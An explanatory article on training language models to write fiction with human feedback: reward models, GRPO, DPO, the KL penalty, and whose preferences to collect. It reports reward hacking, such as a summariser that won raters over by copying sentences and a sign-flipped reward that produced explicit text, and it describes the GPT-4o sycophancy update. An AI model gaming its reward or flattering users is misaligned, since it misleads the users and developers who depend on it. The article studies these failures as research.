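# Training language models on feedback to write fiction, and how the reward drifts from the quality intended

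## How a language model is trained on feedback about its writing

When a language model is trained on feedback, people or programs grade its drafts, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that drafts like the well-graded ones become more likely. This method turned raw language models into assistants that follow instructions, and researchers now also use it to make models write better stories. Grading is the difficult part, because no formula computes whether a story is good. The training has to use a number that stands in for the story's quality.

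The *intended quality* is what the people who commission the training want from the writing. The model is trained only on a *proxy*, which is any measurable stand-in for that quality, such as a rater's choice between two stories or a score from a program.

### Pretraining, demonstrations and the loop

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the passage. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a story more or less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives draft y after prompt x.

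In pretraining, the first stage, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including bad prose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people with very different goals and skills wrote the training text, so a developer still has to select the behaviour they want from the much wider range the model has learned.

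Supervised fine-tuning first narrows what the model writes by training it on chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. One of the paper's example prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller and better collection of text.

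Imitation has a drawback for fiction: somebody has to write the good story first. People can often compare two texts more easily than they can write an expert one, and the rest of the procedure relies on this. The policy writes several drafts for a prompt. A *scorer*, meaning any automatic source of reward, gives each draft a number. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring drafts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the changed policy writes the next batch.

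The scorer has to be automatic because there are so many drafts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to write short stories over 200 rounds, with 32 prompts per round and 16 drafts per prompt. This produced 102,400 stories, more than any affordable team of raters could read during the run. Runs can also be modest. *POLARIS* (2026) starts from a model with 9 billion parameters and uses 1,388 pairs of prompts and stories on four graphics processors.

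### Why a program cannot mark a story

In mathematics, the scorer can be a few lines of code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer, and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the scorer is a set of tests. Baldo and colleagues report that such rewards sustain much longer training than rewards learned from human preferences, and that they are now the standard where a task permits them.

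A story can't be checked against a known correct answer. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on scorers for fiction, also says that judging a story is subjective. A program can count a story's words or check that a bear and a seal both appear in it, but a story can pass every such test and still be dull.

The difference between scoring mathematics and scoring fiction is one of degree, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning behind it. So the mathematics checker is a proxy too, but it still correctly identifies whether the answer is right, however strange the text around it becomes. Fiction has no right answer to check, so its scorer has to be based on somebody's taste.

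### From a rater's choice to a score

Developers usually record raters' taste as *preference pairs*, each made up of two texts written for the same prompt and a label showing which one a rater preferred. They then train a *reward model* on the pairs. This is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which makes it output a single number r for a given prompt and text.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

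P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one story scores 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers the first story. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

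For each pair, training computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first story and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. Training fits the scores by adjusting the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

For fiction, an important assumption of the formula is that each story has one score and that disagreement is random variation around it. A probability of 69% could mean that every reader wavers, or that 69 readers in 100 always prefer the first story and the other 31 never do. The reward model treats these cases alike, and optimising for its scores will favour the majority preference in both.

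Reward models do not fit raters' choices very closely. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models may not have been able to do much better. These figures cover instructions of all kinds, and only a small share involved stories.

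### From scores to a changed model

InstructGPT's developers used an optimiser called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each draft's score with an estimate of the expected score, which normally comes from an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the extra network. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several drafts for one prompt and uses their average score as the estimate. A draft's *advantage* is its score minus that average.

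Take four drafts of one story with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.55.

| Draft | Score | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.4 |

The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in drafts 3 and 4 and lowers it for drafts 1 and 2, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the draft, moving it further in the same direction does not increase the training objective.

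The last column shows the original version from *DeepSeekMath*, which includes the division. Baldo and colleagues leave it out. The choice matters when scores are close. If four drafts score 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56, the division gives the best one an advantage of about 1.4, the same as a draft that beat its group's average by 0.35. When a reward model scores the prose, a gap of 0.01 may well be noise, but the division makes it affect training as much as the larger gap.

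GRPO also doesn't measure how good a story is in absolute terms. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a draft compares with others for the same prompt. The highest-scoring of four dreary drafts is therefore still reinforced. In the usual form, every token of a draft receives the same advantage, even if the story has a fine opening and a weak ending. The optimiser can separate the two only statistically, over many drafts in which good openings appear with different endings.

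### The penalty on drift

Left to itself, this procedure would push the policy wherever the scores are highest. Most recipes therefore charge for distance from the model that the training started from. Write π₀ for that starting model. The reward for a draft becomes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The ratio is the draft's probability now divided by its probability at the start. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain story, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the draft loses 0.3 from its reward. A larger β makes this penalty larger. Averaged over the policy's own drafts, the logarithm is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

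Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on texts like those it trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to those texts. The penalty also preserves variety and counters *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a model's output to a few similar texts.

How hard the penalty binds is easiest to see from the policy that would be best under it, which has an exact form:

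π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal result is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by score. Take two stories that the starting model was equally likely to write, with scores 0.8 apart. At β = 1, the higher-scoring story becomes about 2.2 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.1, it becomes about 3,000 times as probable, which makes the other's probability negligible by comparison. A real training run only approaches this ideal, but the arithmetic shows why a small change in β can determine whether a model still writes a wide range of stories.

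Some training for mathematics omits the penalty, including that in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which scores answers with a rule-based checker. This seems reasonable because a checker of final answers, unlike a reward model for fiction, does not become less accurate as the text grows more unusual.

### Training on the pairs directly

The formula for the ideal policy has a second use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

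r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the prompt's term cancels. What remains expresses a rater's choice through the policy's own probabilities, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. The method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. With w for the story that the rater preferred and l for the one the rater turned down, the loss for a pair is

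−log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

The loss compares how much more likely the preferred and rejected stories have each become since training began, and it falls as the gap widens in favour of the preferred story. At the start π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred story and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 at β = 0.1. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

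Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Online DPO* samples new pairs from the current policy and has a scorer rank them, which restores the loop of drafts, scores and updates. Both versions still rely on a proxy for quality, because they learn from the rankings in the pairs, including any errors in the judgements behind them.

### The first trial on fiction

The approach reached fiction in 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took OpenAI's GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model that is very small by present standards, and trained it further on a collection of books. The model continued passages of 32 to 64 tokens by another 24, roughly a sentence. Raters picked the best of four continuations of each passage, looking for "positive and happy" text for one model and "vividly descriptive" text for another. The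 researchers asked for choices rather than scores because, in early tests, people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained marks.

About 5,000 such choices were enough. On 1,024 test passages, raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. A descriptive continuation might read, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." Raters also preferred the model tuned for happiness on people's choices to one trained on the scores of a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews, by 77% to 23%.

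The result deserves some skepticism. Raters from the same company supplied both the training choices and the test verdicts. Ziegler and colleagues themselves called this arrangement "perilous", because it shows that the model fits the raters but not whether the raters' choices reflected what anyone cared about. Agreement was also poor. On four-way choices for happiness, where guessing would give 25%, the hired raters matched the researchers 38% of the time, and the researchers matched one another about 60% of the time. Writing one sentence with one desired trait is also much simpler than writing a story. Since the raters were judging style, the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

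An overnight accident showed that the optimiser pursues the reward it is given even when that reward is wrong. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pushed the model towards natural language. Raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward favoured it. By morning the model wrote fluent, explicit text after any opening, however innocent.

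### Two faults in a proxy

Wang and colleagues write r* for the true objective, which nobody can observe, and r̃ for the proxy. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks texts differently from r*. This can happen in two different ways, and Ziegler and colleagues encountered one of them when they moved from fiction to summaries.

A proxy for quality can be wrong from the start. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers told raters to penalise inaccurate or redundant summaries but did not mention copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers disagreed, judging the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They explained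 that raters wanted to work fast, and a copied sentence is quick to approve.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, because a better reward model would have predicted the same hurried choices more accurately. The same problem arises in fiction when raters skim or mistake ornate prose for good prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert writing.

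A proxy can also be accurate on ordinary text and fail on the unusual text that optimisation produces. Suppose that raters compare stories with one to five similes on a page and prefer those with more. A reward model that learns to give higher scores for more similes will predict their choices well. But it may also score ten similes higher than five, and forty higher still, so optimisation pushes the policy towards pages that no rater has seen. The training pairs contain no evidence of where the raters' preference would stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the danger to the training loop, in which the policy keeps generating new text from its own changing probabilities.

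*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, states that a reward that predicts well on the original texts is not guaranteed to predict well on the texts that the optimised policy writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a small mathematical case in which the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable output.

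Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on preference pairs held back from training. This check misses both faults. If the raters valued the wrong thing, the held-back pairs contain the same mistake. Those pairs also contain no strange text, so they can't reveal whether the reward model fails on it.

The remedies also differ. Problems with hurried or unqualified raters can be addressed with different raters or different instructions. When the reward model is scoring text too unlike its training data, the remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current drafts or to strengthen the penalty on drift. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting comparisons throughout training. This improved summaries but made no difference to continuations of fiction, perhaps because the continuations were only 24 tokens long and a tight KL limit kept the policy from changing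 much. The penalty helps less when raters value the wrong thing, because it slows the policy's movement towards what they reward without changing its direction.

A fault in the raters' judgement can look the same from outside as a fault in the reward model's prediction of that judgement. In the story-writing run of Baldo and colleagues, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark of creative writing fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 at the end. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation, and either fault could have produced it. One way to find out which did would be to show early and late drafts to the people whose preferences trained the reward model. If they still preferred the late drafts, as the raters of 2019 preferred the copied summaries, the fault would lie in their judgement. If they disliked the late drafts, the reward model would have mispredicted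 their preferences on text they had never read.

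## Choosing whose judgement of a story counts

A better reward model can't fix training that starts from the wrong preferences, so a developer who wants better stories has to decide early whose preferences to collect. There are four main sources. Crowd workers judge texts for an hourly wage. Professional writers and editors charge more and are trained to read closely. Ordinary readers read for enjoyment. Chatbot users leave signals, such as a thumbs-up or a repeated request, without being asked for a considered judgement. These groups often disagree about fiction, and in some experiments they rank the same kinds of text in opposite orders.

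### Crowd workers and trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the first two groups directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content required.

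Readers then saw one human passage and one machine passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's own passage and chose the closer imitation. One group of readers was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other was 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

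In a second version of the contest, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and entered the models' passages against the same human ones. These models were trained by imitation, with no feedback from raters.

| Share choosing the machine passage | Better written: prompted model | Better written: fine-tuned model | Closer imitation: prompted model | Closer imitation: fine-tuned model |
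|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than these percentages. It gives 8.16 for the trained readers' view of the fine-tuned imitations, which corresponds to 74% in the table. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Choosing one passage means rejecting the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and (0.74 / 0.26)² is about 8.1. The percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

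Comparing human passages with those from prompted models, trained readers judged the human passage better written almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the model's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' passages, and each chose them more often than before.

The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On the writing quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If choices split evenly between two options, a kappa of 0.08 means two readers pick the same passage about 54% of the time, and 0.41 means about 70%. The general readers' lean towards the machine is still real, because it rests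 on thousands of judgements, but one general reader's vote is very little help in predicting which of two passages the next reader will prefer.

That weakens the case for using crowd workers to save money. Trained readers earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality, or $7.50 each, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes six minutes, including the short written explanation the researchers required, a general reader's vote costs $1.50. At these rates, the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 would cost $37,500 from trained readers and $7,500 from general readers. Crowd work also needs checking. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and people who used AI to write their explanations.

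The trained readers' choices may have measured something besides quality. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the higher the detector's score, the less the trained readers liked the text. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. General readers didn't penalise detectable text. The trained readers may have disliked the clichés, which is a judgement of quality, or they may have recognised a chatbot and marked it down for that. Hiding the labels doesn't rule out the second explanation, because readers may still recognise a chatbot by its style.

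One result suggests that trained readers were judging quality, not just detecting machine-written text. After fine-tuning had removed most of the detectable signs of machine writing, their agreement on writing quality rose to 0.67, even though their overall verdict was fairly close at 58%.

### What untrained readers reward

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) found a sharper split on much shorter texts. The researchers asked 60 amateurs from Prolific and 60 language models to write stories of at most five sentences that included three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. Psychologists use this task to measure creativity. After the researchers removed stories that were far too short or too long, 431 remained.

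Three sets of judges rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The experts were two graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing, so "expert" means less here than it does for the MFA writers. The non-experts were 96 people from Prolific, who judged a subset of 273 stories, with five ratings for each. The third set was the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

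| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of model stories | Correct guesses of the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Experts and non-experts differ by more than a point in opposite directions. The non-experts as a group found the models' stories more creative, even though they correctly identified whether a story came from a person or a model 81% of the time. The experts agreed with one another more closely than the non-experts did, as in the MFA comparison, but two people with similar training are a weak basis for a standard.

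Ismayilzada and colleagues fitted a regression to predict ratings from measurable features of the stories. Experts gave higher ratings mainly to stories that differed more in meaning from others written for the same three words. Non-experts gave lower ratings to such stories and higher ratings to stories with a larger number of different words. The language models' ratings followed the non-experts' pattern, but more strongly. On this evidence, a developer who replaces crowd workers with a model judge to save money would get ratings that exaggerate the crowd workers' preferences.

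The regression is weaker evidence than the ratings themselves, however, because it pools human and machine stories, and the machine stories were both longer and more alike. The five-word phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones. Any group that preferred the machine stories, for whatever reason, would therefore appear to reward length and penalise originality. A stricter test would compare long with short stories, and typical with unusual ones, using only the human stories.

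Even so, such ratings are risky to use as a reward. If raters favour stories with more different words, a model trained on them can raise its score by adding words, which is much easier than inventing a better plot.

### What six stories can show

In 2026 *Judgment and Decision Making* published a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, which many newspapers reported as showing that AI fiction was better than human fiction. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) said that people appreciate AI-generated work more. According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with each ChatGPT story matched in theme to a human one. Readers rated how absorbing and how good their story was, and the ChatGPT stories scored higher on both. Sarcone's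 personal blog post *When AI Writes What We Want to Read* puts the difference at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement.

Each story had about 280 readers, enough to measure its average mark precisely. But people use the study to make a claim about human and machine stories in general, and for that claim the sample is three stories of each kind. Six stories can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so all three ChatGPT stories would beat all three human ones by luck one time in 20. If the reverse result would also have counted as a finding, the chance rises to one in 10, so even the most lopsided result possible would miss the usual threshold of one in 20.

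More readers would barely help. In an invented example on a seven-point scale, readers' marks for the same story have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the average marks of stories by similar authors have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 280 readers per story, the standard error of the difference between the two groups of stories (the typical size of a chance gap) is about 0.33. With 2,800 it is still about 0.33, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which stories were in the study. On an average mark of 4.5, a 6% advantage is 0.27 points, which is less than that error. The same problem arises whenever a study has many readers and few stories.

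Appel, Malecki and colleagues instead collected 200 stories, written by ChatGPT and by 100 students, and had each of 380 readers read one. The readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less transported into the world of the machine stories. The researchers traced this difference to ChatGPT using fewer personal pronouns. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) had 20 readers compare two ChatGPT-4o stories with one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The readers rated the machine stories slightly higher, but one story by Moravia is no better a sample of human fiction than the three in the Villanova study. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's.

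These results suggest that many readers who don't know who or what wrote a story enjoy machine fiction about as much as the human fiction researchers compared it with, and sometimes a little more. They don't establish that readers in general prefer machine stories. A developer choosing raters would do better to spread the votes over many stories, because a thousand votes on six stories would teach a reward model almost nothing about the thousands of others it will have to score.

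The Villanova study is more useful as evidence of why readers enjoy a story. According to Infobae, Weisberg thinks readers preferred the ChatGPT stories because they were easier to read and take in. ChatGPT's versions also tended to state their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them. Training a model with a reward that favours ease of reading would steadily remove whatever readers have to work out, which might suit a bedtime story but would ruin a detective story.

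Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story also affect their ratings. In the study described in Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, the researchers sometimes gave readers a false label, and stories labelled as human scored better whoever had written them. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) also reports that people find the same text less authentic and less enjoyable if they believe AI helped to write it. This bias largely cancels when raters compare two drafts from the same model, because it affects both, but it skews the comparison when preference pairs mix human and machine stories and raters can guess which is which.

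### Signals from people using a product

People's behaviour, as well as their ratings, is evidence of what they enjoy. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people. Half were told that a machine had written it, and half that Brown had. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports that people said they preferred human work, yet most invested as much time and money in the story when it carried the AI label. Ratings and behaviour could therefore lead developers to different conclusions about the same story.

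A company that runs a chatbot can also record millions of behavioural signals, such as thumbs-ups, deletions and repeated requests, at almost no cost each. Votes on Reddit, from which the LitBench dataset draws its story pairs, are similarly plentiful. But these signals are hard to interpret. A chatbot user normally sees one story, written to their own request, and has nothing to compare it with. Two users rarely see the same story, so researchers can't calculate how much users agree.

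*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examines what people ask chatbots for when nobody sets them a task. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access. Of about 573,000 conversations in English, 34% included a request for fiction. About half of those requests were for fan fiction, which uses characters from existing works, and 27% were sexually explicit.

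The requests differ too much for a single idea of a good story to cover them. One user wanted two characters from the video game *Persona 4* to reveal that they were evil, devoted to each other and dressed in new outfits. For that user, a good story kept the characters recognisable and delivered the twist. Another user asked dozens of times for a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, changing small details such as whether her scarf was magical. Over several months, a third user made thousands of starts on a scene in which a character from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour at school. The median opening prompt was 103 words long, so these users often knew in some detail what they wanted. MFA-trained readers would probably mark down many of the stories for clichés, even though the users had often asked for them.

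Repeated requests are especially hard to interpret as a reward signal. Someone who asks for the same story again may have loved the last version or hated it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but argue that pleasure in endless variations is often the better explanation. The logs contain no ratings, so the researchers can't confirm this. If a developer counted every repeat as praise, the model would also be rewarded for stories that fall just short and make people try again.

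The most active users would also dominate such a signal. Two per cent of the people who requested fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the whole collection fell from 34% to 7.1%. A reward that counts conversations equally would train the model largely for the few people who use it most. Counting users equally would give someone with 5,000 requests the same influence as someone with one. WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but the same choice arises for any product with some very heavy users.

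User ratings have already gone wrong as a reward, though not in fiction. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, the case doesn't show how much of the harm came from the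 ratings alone, but it does show that people approved of individual replies while the model as a whole got worse.

### Whose taste should be the target

One argument for relying on expert taste is that it may predict how other readers will feel after repeated exposure. A crowd worker sees a stock phrase once, in one passage, but someone who reads a model's stories every week sees it hundreds of times and stops finding it charming. Trained writers have read enough to tire of it at once. The Villanova study offers some indirect support. In two further experiments, 905 adults tried to tell human stories from machine ones and were right about 40% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Experience with fiction didn't help them, but familiarity with AI systems did, and Weisberg thinks people can learn to recognise the machine style with practice. However, people may recognise a style without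 disliking it, and none of these experiments followed readers long enough to see whether they tired of it.

Experts also agree more often, which makes their preferences easier for a reward model to learn. But agreement can come from shared schooling as well as from accurate judgement. The writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited all came from American MFA programmes and were judging passages by their peers. A model that learned their taste well might write very good workshop fiction even when users had asked for something else.

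One argument for judging stories by readers' enjoyment is that most people read them for pleasure. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of the people who buy books. Gupta and colleagues add that predictability isn't necessarily a fault in genres such as erotica, and that researchers should judge a story against the request that produced it. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who holds that art requires choices at every scale, including countless small ones made in the writing, and that a prompt contains very few choices. Gupta and colleagues reply that some readers of fan fiction may care only about the large choices, such as who the characters are and whom they love. An expert who judges such a story by its sentences would be judging something these readers barely notice.

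Enjoyment is also open to a serious objection, because people don't always endorse what they can't stop consuming. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described being "extremely addicted" to story generators and had just spent a whole week generating. They also cite the literary scholar Mark McGurl, who holds that part of a novel's interest lies in meeting another mind, so fiction that always gives its customers what they want defeats its own purpose. On that view, a model could write stories that please every reader in the moment and still fail at literature.

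Whose judgement should count depends largely on what the reader asked for. The person who wrote a prompt is the best judge of whether the story delivers the characters, genre and ending it specifies. But most prompts leave the prose to the model, so someone else's taste has to guide it. For prose, the evidence favours trained readers, because general readers' votes are so noisy and may reward length and ease of reading. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones, so at least some prose satisfies both.

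### One reward from two pools of raters

Developers often avoid the choice by pooling all the votes. Consider two stories written for a prompt about a widower who sells his house. Story A has lush description and ends by explaining what he has learned. Story B is plainer and ends with him leaving his keys on the kitchen table. Suppose 60% of crowd workers prefer A and 75% of trained writers prefer B, proportions close to those Chakrabarty and colleagues found for prompted models.

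The developer divides $300 equally between the two pools. At $1.50 and $7.50 a vote, that buys 100 crowd votes and 20 writers' votes.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |
| Trained writers | 5 | 15 | −1.10 |
| All votes together | 65 | 55 | +0.17 |

The last column is the difference in scores that a reward model would learn under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. A model trained on all the votes together learns only that A is slightly better.

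Optimisation then magnifies that slight preference. If the starting model was equally likely to write either story, and β, the strength of the penalty on drift, is 0.1, the ideal policy is exp(0.17 / 0.1), or about 5.3, times as likely to write A as B. Between these two stories, it would write A 84% of the time, although only 54% of the votes were for A. Over thousands of prompts with similar votes, the model would learn to explain its endings.

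Although the budget is divided equally, the crowd gets five votes for every one from a writer. To tie stories A and B, the developer would have to spend $300 on 40 writers' votes, against $150 on the crowd's. The learned score would then show no difference between the stories, even though both groups had a clear preference.

The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each pool and average their scores. The average here is (0.41 − 1.10) / 2, or about −0.35, which favours B, whereas pooling the same 120 votes favours A. The results differ because averaging gives the pools equal weight whatever their size and lets the stronger preference count for more. A developer can defend either rule, but should choose one before training and keep the two pools' votes separate so that the disagreement stays visible.

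## Training a reward model on preferences between stories

After choosing raters, developers use the raters' votes to train a reward model to score stories. They collect pairs of stories in which raters preferred one, discard pairs where something other than the writing may have decided the vote, train the model on the rest, and test it on pairs it hasn't seen. Discarding the misleading pairs takes the most care because the model learns whatever distinguishes preferred stories from rejected ones. If most of the preferred stories are longer, it learns to favour length.

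### Turning Reddit votes into pairs

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, took their pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short story and other users vote for the stories they like. Raw vote counts are a poor way to compare two stories. A story that appears in the first hour has longer to collect votes than one that appears the next day, and a win by four votes to three means very little. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that met these conditions:

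| Condition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each story has at least 10 votes | Small counts differ by chance |
| Each story has at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens | Fragments and very long stories |
| The vote counts differ by at least 25% | Near-ties |
| The winner appeared after the loser | Early stories collect votes for longer |
| Winners are longer than losers as often as they are shorter | Length predicts votes |

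Before the researchers balanced the lengths, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. A program that always chose the story with more words would have been right equally often.

The filters left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. To test the filters, the researchers trained a small model on less strictly filtered data. With 395,000 pairs not filtered for posting time, its accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs filtered for posting time but not for length, it reached 70% but strongly favoured longer stories. The fully filtered set gave better results with less than a twentieth as many pairs as the larger of these sets. It had some advantage because the test pairs had passed the same filters, but a bias towards length would be a fault on any test.

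Filters can't remove the influence of Reddit voters' taste. To identify that taste, Fein and colleagues fitted a simple model to 32 interpretable features of the text, and it predicted 61% of the winners. Winning stories had more introspection, more jokes about being a story, and more witty or darkly funny dialogue. The largest weight was against sustained first-person narration. The researchers take the features as evidence that votes reflect literary quality, and some of the features probably do reflect it. But a reward that marks down first-person narration would penalise a lot of good fiction.

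### One number or a written verdict

The reward models described so far are *scalar*: they give each story one number. A *generative reward model* usually reads two stories and writes a letter to indicate which is better, either alone or after some reasoning. The reasoning lets a developer see the reasons given for the verdict, but comparing stories in pairs takes more computation. A scalar model scores 16 drafts in 16 readings, while comparing every draft with every other takes 120, or 240 if the model reads each pair in both orders. Researchers often use both orders because the verdict can depend on which story comes first. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, uses both orders on LitBench, so the 2,480 test pairs produce 4,960 verdicts.

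| Scorer | Accuracy on LitBench's test pairs |
|---|---|
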